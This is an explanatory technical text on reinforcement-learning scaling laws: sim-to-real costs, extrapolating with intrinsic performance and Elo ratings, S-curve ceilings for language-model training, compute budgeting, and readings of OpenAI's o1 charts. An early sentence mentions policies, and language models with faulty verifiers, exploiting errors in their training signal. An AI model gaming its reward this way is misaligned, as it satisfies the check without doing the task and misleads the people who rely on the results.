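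Training in a simulator avoids most of these costs, provided the policy still works on the real machine. Simulators simplify friction, contact and sensor noise, and a policy can learn to exploit errors in the simulated physics, much as a language model exploits a faulty verifier. One common remedy, *domain randomisation*, varies properties such as mass, friction and delay from one episode to the next, so the policy has to handle a range of conditions meant to include the real ones. This usually takes more simulated steps and can make the policy more cautious than the real machine requires.

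Combining simulated and robot steps into one count would hide this trade-off. At ten actions per second, 100 hours on a robot add 3.6 million steps, less than 0.4% of a billion-step simulated run, but may still be the most expensive part of the project.

The finished policy also needs physical tests. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, an engineer needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. At 30 seconds each, these take two and a half hours. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts and 25 hours. The engineer has to start again after any change to the policy.

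## Measured scaling laws and how far they extrapolate

When a full-size run is too expensive to repeat, an engineer can train many smaller agents, fit a curve called a scaling law to the results, and extend it to larger sizes. Because the curve comes from real runs, it already includes the effects of noise, credit assignment and exploration, at least at the sizes tested. Whether it still holds for a run ten or a hundred times larger depends partly on which quantity it describes.

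### Choosing a quantity to extrapolate

Mean episode return, the obvious measure of performance, depends on how the task's designer awarded points. In StarPilot, reaching the end of a level earns a bonus of 10. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises the agent's chance of reaching the end from 5% to 50%. The bonus then adds 4.5 points to the mean return, although the previous tenfold increase may have added almost nothing. A line fitted to the earlier runs would greatly underestimate the new return, while a line fitted to the jump would soon overestimate later returns, because the bonus can never add more than 10 points.

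Hilton and colleagues replace the return with *intrinsic performance*, the smallest amount of training compute with which any network in the same family reaches that return. Suppose a small network reaches a return of 15 after $3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs, a medium one after $10^{15}$ and a large one after $2 \times 10^{15}$. Every agent with a return of 15 then has an intrinsic performance of $10^{15}$ FLOPs, however much compute its own training used.

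Measured this way, performance $I$ approximately followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$ and the number of time steps $E$:

$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \left(\frac{a}{N}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{b}{E}\right)^{q}$$

The other symbols are constants fitted separately for each task. The first term on the right shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the agent gets more experience. If the network is already very large, only more experience helps, and if the agent already has a great deal of experience, only a larger network helps.

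The formula also gives the best network size for a fixed budget. If the environment costs nothing to run, compute is proportional to $N$ times $E$, so a larger network gets fewer time steps. Setting $E = C/N$ and minimising the right-hand side gives

$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\,q/(p+q)}$$

If $p$ and $q$ are equal, the best network size grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute should go to a network ten times as large, trained for ten times as long. The measured exponents varied widely. The table compares them with two measurements that Hilton and colleagues cite for language models.

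| Task | Exponent for the best size | Growth in the best size for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Three Procgen games | 0.40–0.65 | 6–20 times |
| Digits, with various horizons | 0.66–0.80 | 21–40 times |
| Dota 2, one player per side | 0.76 | 33 times |
| Language, earlier measurement | 0.73 | 29 times |
| Language, more careful measurement | 0.50 | 10 times |

The exponent in the two language rows fell from 0.73 to 0.50 when another team measured it more carefully. Hilton and colleagues' method is closer to the earlier one, so the other rows may also be unreliable. They say every task might have an exponent of about 0.5 if measured well enough, but call their own results inconclusive on this.

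The coefficients differed far more than the exponents. Digits with a one-step horizon and Dota 2 have similar exponents, but the training times they require for a network of the same size differ 2,000-fold. For models that generate data, the corresponding difference between small images and text was about 20-fold. Dota 2's longer horizon could account for part of the 2,000-fold difference, since a longer horizon increased the compute needed for each network size in the digit experiment.

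Hilton and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions that depend on the precise values. The power law fitted well only after they discarded the start of training, usually at least the first 1/64. In the digit task, the exponent for experience was lower early in training than late. Some of the larger networks in that task were not trained long enough to become the most efficient choice at any budget, so their part of the curve was an extrapolation. The Dota 2 results came from one seed per network size.

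Intrinsic performance also can't predict a return that no agent has reached, because its definition requires a measured return. Hilton and colleagues could estimate that an infinitely wide StarPilot network would match their largest one in about half as many time steps, but not what return ten times the compute would produce.

Two of the tasks had a score that improved smoothly by itself. In CoinRun, every attempt either succeeds or fails, and the ratio of failures to successes fell as $I^{-0.40}$ in the easy version and $I^{-0.48}$ in the hard one. Ten times the compute cuts the ratio to about 40% of its previous value in the easy version and 33% in the hard one. In Dota 2, ratings based on which agents beat which also improved smoothly, except among the strongest agents.

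### Ratings from simulated contests

Most single-player games have no opponents to rate an agent against. Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, got around this by turning the agents' scores into contests. They reserved 1,024 game instances for evaluation and had every trained agent play them. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on an instance won it, and a tie counted as half a win. They then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a difference of $d$ points corresponds to a win rate of

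$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A win by one point counts the same as a win by fifty, so a large bonus can't cause a jump by itself. A random policy has a rating of zero.

They trained agents on StarPilot and Craftax with budgets $C$ from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOPs and fitted a straight line to the best rating at each budget:

$$\text{StarPilot: } 241 \log_{10} C - 3186 \qquad \text{Craftax: } 224 \log_{10} C - 1987$$

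According to these lines, a StarPilot agent should win on 80% of instances against one trained with a tenth of the compute, and a Craftax agent on 78%.

Zheng and colleagues then trained agents with 10 and 100 times the largest budget used for the fit. Few earlier studies of reinforcement learning had tested their laws in this way. The win-rate error in the table is the difference between 50% and the forecast agent's expected win rate against the actual agent. The last column expresses the same error as a ratio, the compute used divided by the compute at which the line predicts the measured rating.

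| Game | Compute (FLOPs) | Forecast rating | Measured rating | Win-rate error (points) | Actual cost relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | $10^{18}$ | 1,152 | 1,111 | +5.8 | 1.5 times |
| Craftax | $10^{18}$ | 2,043 | 2,088 | −6.4 | 0.6 times |
| StarPilot | $10^{19}$ | 1,393 | 1,312 | +11.3 | 2.2 times |
| Craftax | $10^{19}$ | 2,267 | 2,186 | +11.4 | 2.3 times |

An error of about a factor of two after a hundredfold extrapolation is small compared with the error of the worst-case bounds, which can be off by many orders of magnitude. Extrapolating mean episode return worked much less well. In StarPilot, a line fitted the smaller runs well but missed the larger ones, and in Craftax it did not fit even the smaller runs.

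Both forecasts at $10^{19}$ FLOPs were too high, though, and progress in Craftax may have been slowing. For agents of the forecast size at both budgets, the last tenfold increase in compute added only 123 points in Craftax, not the expected 224. At that rate, gaining another 224 points would take about 66 times the compute instead of 10. Two budgets are too few to establish a new trend, but the shortfall is a good reason not to extend the earlier trend much further.

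Forecasts of the training settings were accurate enough to use. Zheng and colleagues fitted rules for batch size and learning rate on budgets up to $10^{16}$ FLOPs and tested them at $10^{17}$. The predicted settings gave a mean return of 32.0 in StarPilot, compared with 32.3 for the best settings they found, and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 64.8. At $10^{18}$ FLOPs, the predicted network size was 31% too large for StarPilot and 3% too large for Craftax. The StarPilot error lowered the win rate by only about one point, because performance changes slowly near the best size.

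With the largest budget, the Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%, but it used 135 billion frames of experience, about 34 times as many as the earlier agent. Zheng and colleagues chose the size that made the best use of compute, which was reasonable for a fast simulated game but could be far too expensive on a robot.

A rating also compares agents only within one group, so engineers can't tell from a forecast of 2,267 how many points the agent will score or whether it will complete the task, which many of them need to know. All the agents used the same actor-critic algorithm, and Zheng and colleagues leave to future work whether their results hold for other algorithms.

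### A reversal in Craftax and the price of the search

A larger budget normally favours a larger network, but the straight line for Craftax doesn't show a stretch where the best network size fell as the budget grew. When Zheng and colleagues compared two sizes, the larger network was better at $10^{14}$ FLOPs, worse at $3 \times 10^{14}$ and better again at $10^{15}$.

They connect the reversal to ray interference, in which the agents stopped fighting as they learned to enter the dungeon. An agent that swaps one skill for another can reuse the same part of its network, so it doesn't need a larger network. The smaller network also uses less compute per frame, so it can train on more frames with the same total compute. In supervised learning, by contrast, a network has to keep fitting its old examples as new ones arrive, so more data usually requires more capacity.

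Zheng and colleagues excluded the budget of $10^{14}$ FLOPs when they fitted the rules for batch size and learning rate in Craftax. They could recognise it as an exception because they had also trained at larger budgets. An engineer whose largest budget was $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs would have seen the smaller network perform better and might have concluded that larger budgets call for smaller networks. Because the reversal depends on the game's rules as well as the algorithm, Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single law covers all environments.

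Finding the laws took far more compute than using them. For each budget, the search covered 7 learning rates, 7 batch sizes and 4 network sizes, or 196 combinations. Zheng and colleagues report five seeds at the largest of these budgets. If they used five seeds at every budget, each took 980 runs, and StarPilot's seven budgets took 6,860. These runs total about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, and the ten-seed runs used to fit the network size and the rating add another $10^{19}$.

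The search uses about 15 times as much compute as training one agent with $10^{19}$ FLOPs. Somebody who wants only that agent would probably use less compute by making a few attempts with sensible settings. The search would use only 1.5% as much compute as a run of $10^{22}$ FLOPs, but such a run would be 100,000 times larger than the largest one in the fit.

### A ceiling for language models

For language models, the usual measure is the pass rate, which can't exceed 100%, so a line that keeps rising must eventually fail. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

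$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the initial pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems.

The study's longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The pass rate was measured on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, with 16 answers per problem. A curve fitted to the data from about 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the pass rate did level off near 65%.

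A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered its prediction to 74%, while the S-shaped curve's stayed at 64.5%. The power law gave the right ceiling only when Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the later part of the run, and by then an engineer has already spent much of the money.

The table shows how far each forecast went beyond its data. The third row refers to tests in which Khatri and colleagues changed one part of their training recipe at a time.

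| Forecast | Data used for the fit | Longest run tested | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2 times |
| Khatri and colleagues, Llama-4 Scout | up to 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 times |
| Khatri and colleagues, changes to the recipe | up to 8,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 GPU-hours | 2 times |
| Zheng and colleagues, both games | up to $10^{17}$ FLOPs | $10^{19}$ FLOPs | 100 times |

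Doubling the compute is a weak test of a curve that is already levelling off. With invented values of $R_0 = 25\%$, $A = 65\%$, $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 5{,}000$ hours, the pass rate is 61.4% after 50,000 hours and 63.1% after 100,000, so a forecast of no change would be wrong by less than 2 points. Three repeated runs gave ceilings that varied by up to 1.5 points either way, and Khatri and colleagues suggest a margin of error of 2 points.

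The curve was probably more useful for choosing a training recipe than for predicting the last half of a run. Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours, much of it to compare training methods. Some changes raised the fitted ceiling. For example, using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, which reduces the disagreement between the generating and training programs, raised it from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling or made little difference.

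These effects aren't simply additive. When Khatri and colleagues removed the 32-bit layer from their finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model reached about the same ceiling, apparently because the other parts of the recipe had made training less sensitive to rounding errors. The layer still helped Scout, a larger model. An engineer therefore can't estimate a recipe's benefit by measuring each part separately and combining the results.

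The performance ceiling also depends on the model and training setup. Scout, the larger model, outperformed the smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Increasing the maximum answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, as did larger batches.

The formula can only rise with compute, so it can't describe a run that collapses. Khatri and colleagues' original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were running past the length limit. A curve fitted to the first 3,000 hours would have estimated a performance ceiling without predicting this instability. The forecasts are also for performance on new problems from the same source as the training data. In runs with small batches, results on other benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising.

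### Dividing a budget

A forecast for a given amount of compute still leaves open how to spend it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure the compute for generating answers by their number:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

With a budget of about a million answers and batches of $B_p = 32$ problems, an engineer could make $M = 4{,}096$ updates with $n = 8$ attempts at each problem, or $M = 64$ updates with $n = 512$ attempts.

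Cheng and colleagues tested many such combinations on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. Small groups of attempts gave quick early gains and then levelled off, while large groups kept improving for longer. The best group size therefore rose with the budget, up to a limit. On easier problems, groups of up to 2,048 attempts did no better than groups of 512.

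The same trend appeared on easy and hard problems, but for different reasons. One of the models initially solved the easy problems 30% to 60% of the time, and more attempts mainly made it solve them more reliably. It initially solved the hard problems at most 6% of the time, and more attempts helped it find rare successes. The best number of attempts also depended on the model and the problem set, so an engineer can reuse the general rule but not the value of 512.

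Khatri and colleagues found almost no effect when they varied the attempts per problem from 8 to 32. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result, because Khatri and colleagues tested a much narrower range and used fewer problems as attempts increased, which kept the total batch the same size. In Cheng and colleagues' main comparison, the number of problems stayed fixed, so more attempts also meant a larger batch and fewer updates.

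Cheng and colleagues fitted their curves to the least compute that any run needed to reach each new level of reward. This is a sensible way to find the best use of a compute budget, but it favours lucky runs, much as reporting the best of five seeds does. Grouping the rewards into bins reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. They also counted answers instead of tokens, because nobody knows in advance how long the answers will become. They report that counting tokens leads to similar rules.

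Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) also studied mathematical reasoning in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Zheng and colleagues put all three of these language-model studies in a separate category because the studies measure quantities such as the pass rate on a particular dataset. The studies' formulas can't be applied directly to a game or a robot, where an engineer may have neither a fixed list of problems nor several attempts at each one.

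Agents that learn action values can train on the same experience repeatedly, so another choice is how many gradient updates to make per time step. This number is called the *update-to-data ratio*. Suppose an agent needs a million time steps at a ratio of 1, but only 400,000 at a ratio of 4. At the higher ratio, it makes 1.6 million updates instead of a million. If a time step costs as much as an update, the two runs cost the same. If a time step costs ten times as much, as it might on a robot, the higher ratio cuts the total cost by about half.

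*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* fits this trade-off between data and compute on small runs and reports that the fits extrapolated reliably to larger ones. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) examines how network size should change with the ratio, which the first paper did not concentrate on. It studies how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger network and more updates per time step. Both papers cover agents that collect new experience as they learn, so their rules may not apply to agents that learn from a fixed dataset.

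### Rankings that change with the amount of data

Scaling laws matter even for choosing the cheaper of two algorithms, because the answer can change with the budget. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) compared seven versions of Q-learning on Atari games. Researchers had developed these versions for runs of 200 million frames, but many newer studies use a benchmark that allows only 100,000 interactions.

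In the long runs, the strongest methods, including C51, QR-DQN and IQN, predict the whole distribution of possible returns. The 2016 *dueling* network predicts only the average return, with separate outputs for the value of a situation and the advantage of each action. The table gives scores after 100,000 interactions, on a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%.

| Algorithm | Median over games | Mean over games |
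|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 23.0% | 29.2% |
| C51 | 9.4% | 31.1% |
| Double Q-learning | 9.2% | 31.7% |
| Prioritised replay | 8.4% | 27.9% |
| QR-DQN | 8.2% | 21.7% |
| IQN | 5.3% | 20.5% |
| DQN | 4.8% | 15.4% |

The dueling network's median score was more than twice that of any other method, but its mean score was slightly below those of C51 and double Q-learning, so its ranking depends on which average is used. IQN scored well below it on both measures. Korkmaz reports that the methods that learn distributions needed orders of magnitude more experience to match the dueling network.

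Korkmaz explains the reversal with a theoretical result for linear value functions. Over $K$ episodes, the best guarantee for an agent's total shortfall from the optimal policy grows roughly as

$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,\mathcal{I}K$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $\mathcal{I}$ measures how badly the features fit the task. The first term comes from learning the weights, and the second from errors that no amount of learning can remove. For a small model with $d = 10$ and $\mathcal{I} = 0.01$, the formula gives about 1,300 after 10,000 episodes, compared with 10,000 for a large model with $d = 100$ and $\mathcal{I} = 0.0001$. After 100 million episodes, it gives 3.3 million for the small model and 1.1 million for the large one, so the large model is now better. The formula describes worst cases and does not cover neural networks, but it shows how a model with more to learn can do worse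 at first and still do better after enough episodes.

Choosing the wrong comparison can make a new method look much better than it is. DrQ adds altered copies of the images to a dueling network's training data. Its original paper reported an 82% improvement over an algorithm derived from one of the best long-run methods. Korkmaz found an improvement of only 11% over the plain dueling network, and a later reproduction of DrQ scored lower than the plain network.

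Khatri and colleagues found similar crossings in language-model training, where some methods that did well with little compute had lower ceilings. They therefore fit a curve to each method and compared the ceilings instead of the early scores. This works only if the small runs last long enough for the curve to start bending.

### A slope read from two charts

AI companies rarely publish the data needed to fit such a curve to their largest models, so outsiders have had to work from charts. In October 2025, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord) compared two charts that OpenAI had released with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on AIME problems against compute on a logarithmic axis. One varies the compute used for reinforcement learning. The other varies the compute used for *inference*, which increases as the finished model reasons for longer about each problem.

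A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would therefore take two hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times as much compute.

Ord checked this against a chart for o3, a later OpenAI model, that covers a 10,000-fold increase in training. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%, close to the predicted slope. Comparisons between successive models also fitted the pattern. Ord estimated that o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and it matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens.

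The figure of 10,000 is a round number. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times the compute, while the o3 chart implies about 7,400 times. Misreading a chart by a few points can change the multiple by thousands, because the error is in the exponent.

Ord argued that the early gains had nevertheless added little to total training compute, because companies started from so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two use equal compute, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. He therefore expected that after perhaps one more tenfold increase, further gains from reinforcement learning would no longer come with so little added compute. He estimated that a gain as large as the step from one numbered GPT model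 to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agreed that extra inference often seems cheaper than extra training for tasks a model can already solve. But it recommended taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", because the slopes came from a few points on charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a later version of the essay, partly addresses this with a copy of the o1 chart that has relative numbers on its axes and confirms the hundredfold range. That chart adds no data points and doesn't show how OpenAI trained the models.

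Epoch AI's stronger objection was that the slope depends on the training method. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, performance rose more than twice as steeply with their best recipe as with GRPO, although they used far less compute than OpenAI probably did. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost. If a better method doubled the slope in Ord's chart, the same gain in accuracy would take 100 times more training instead of 10,000 times more.
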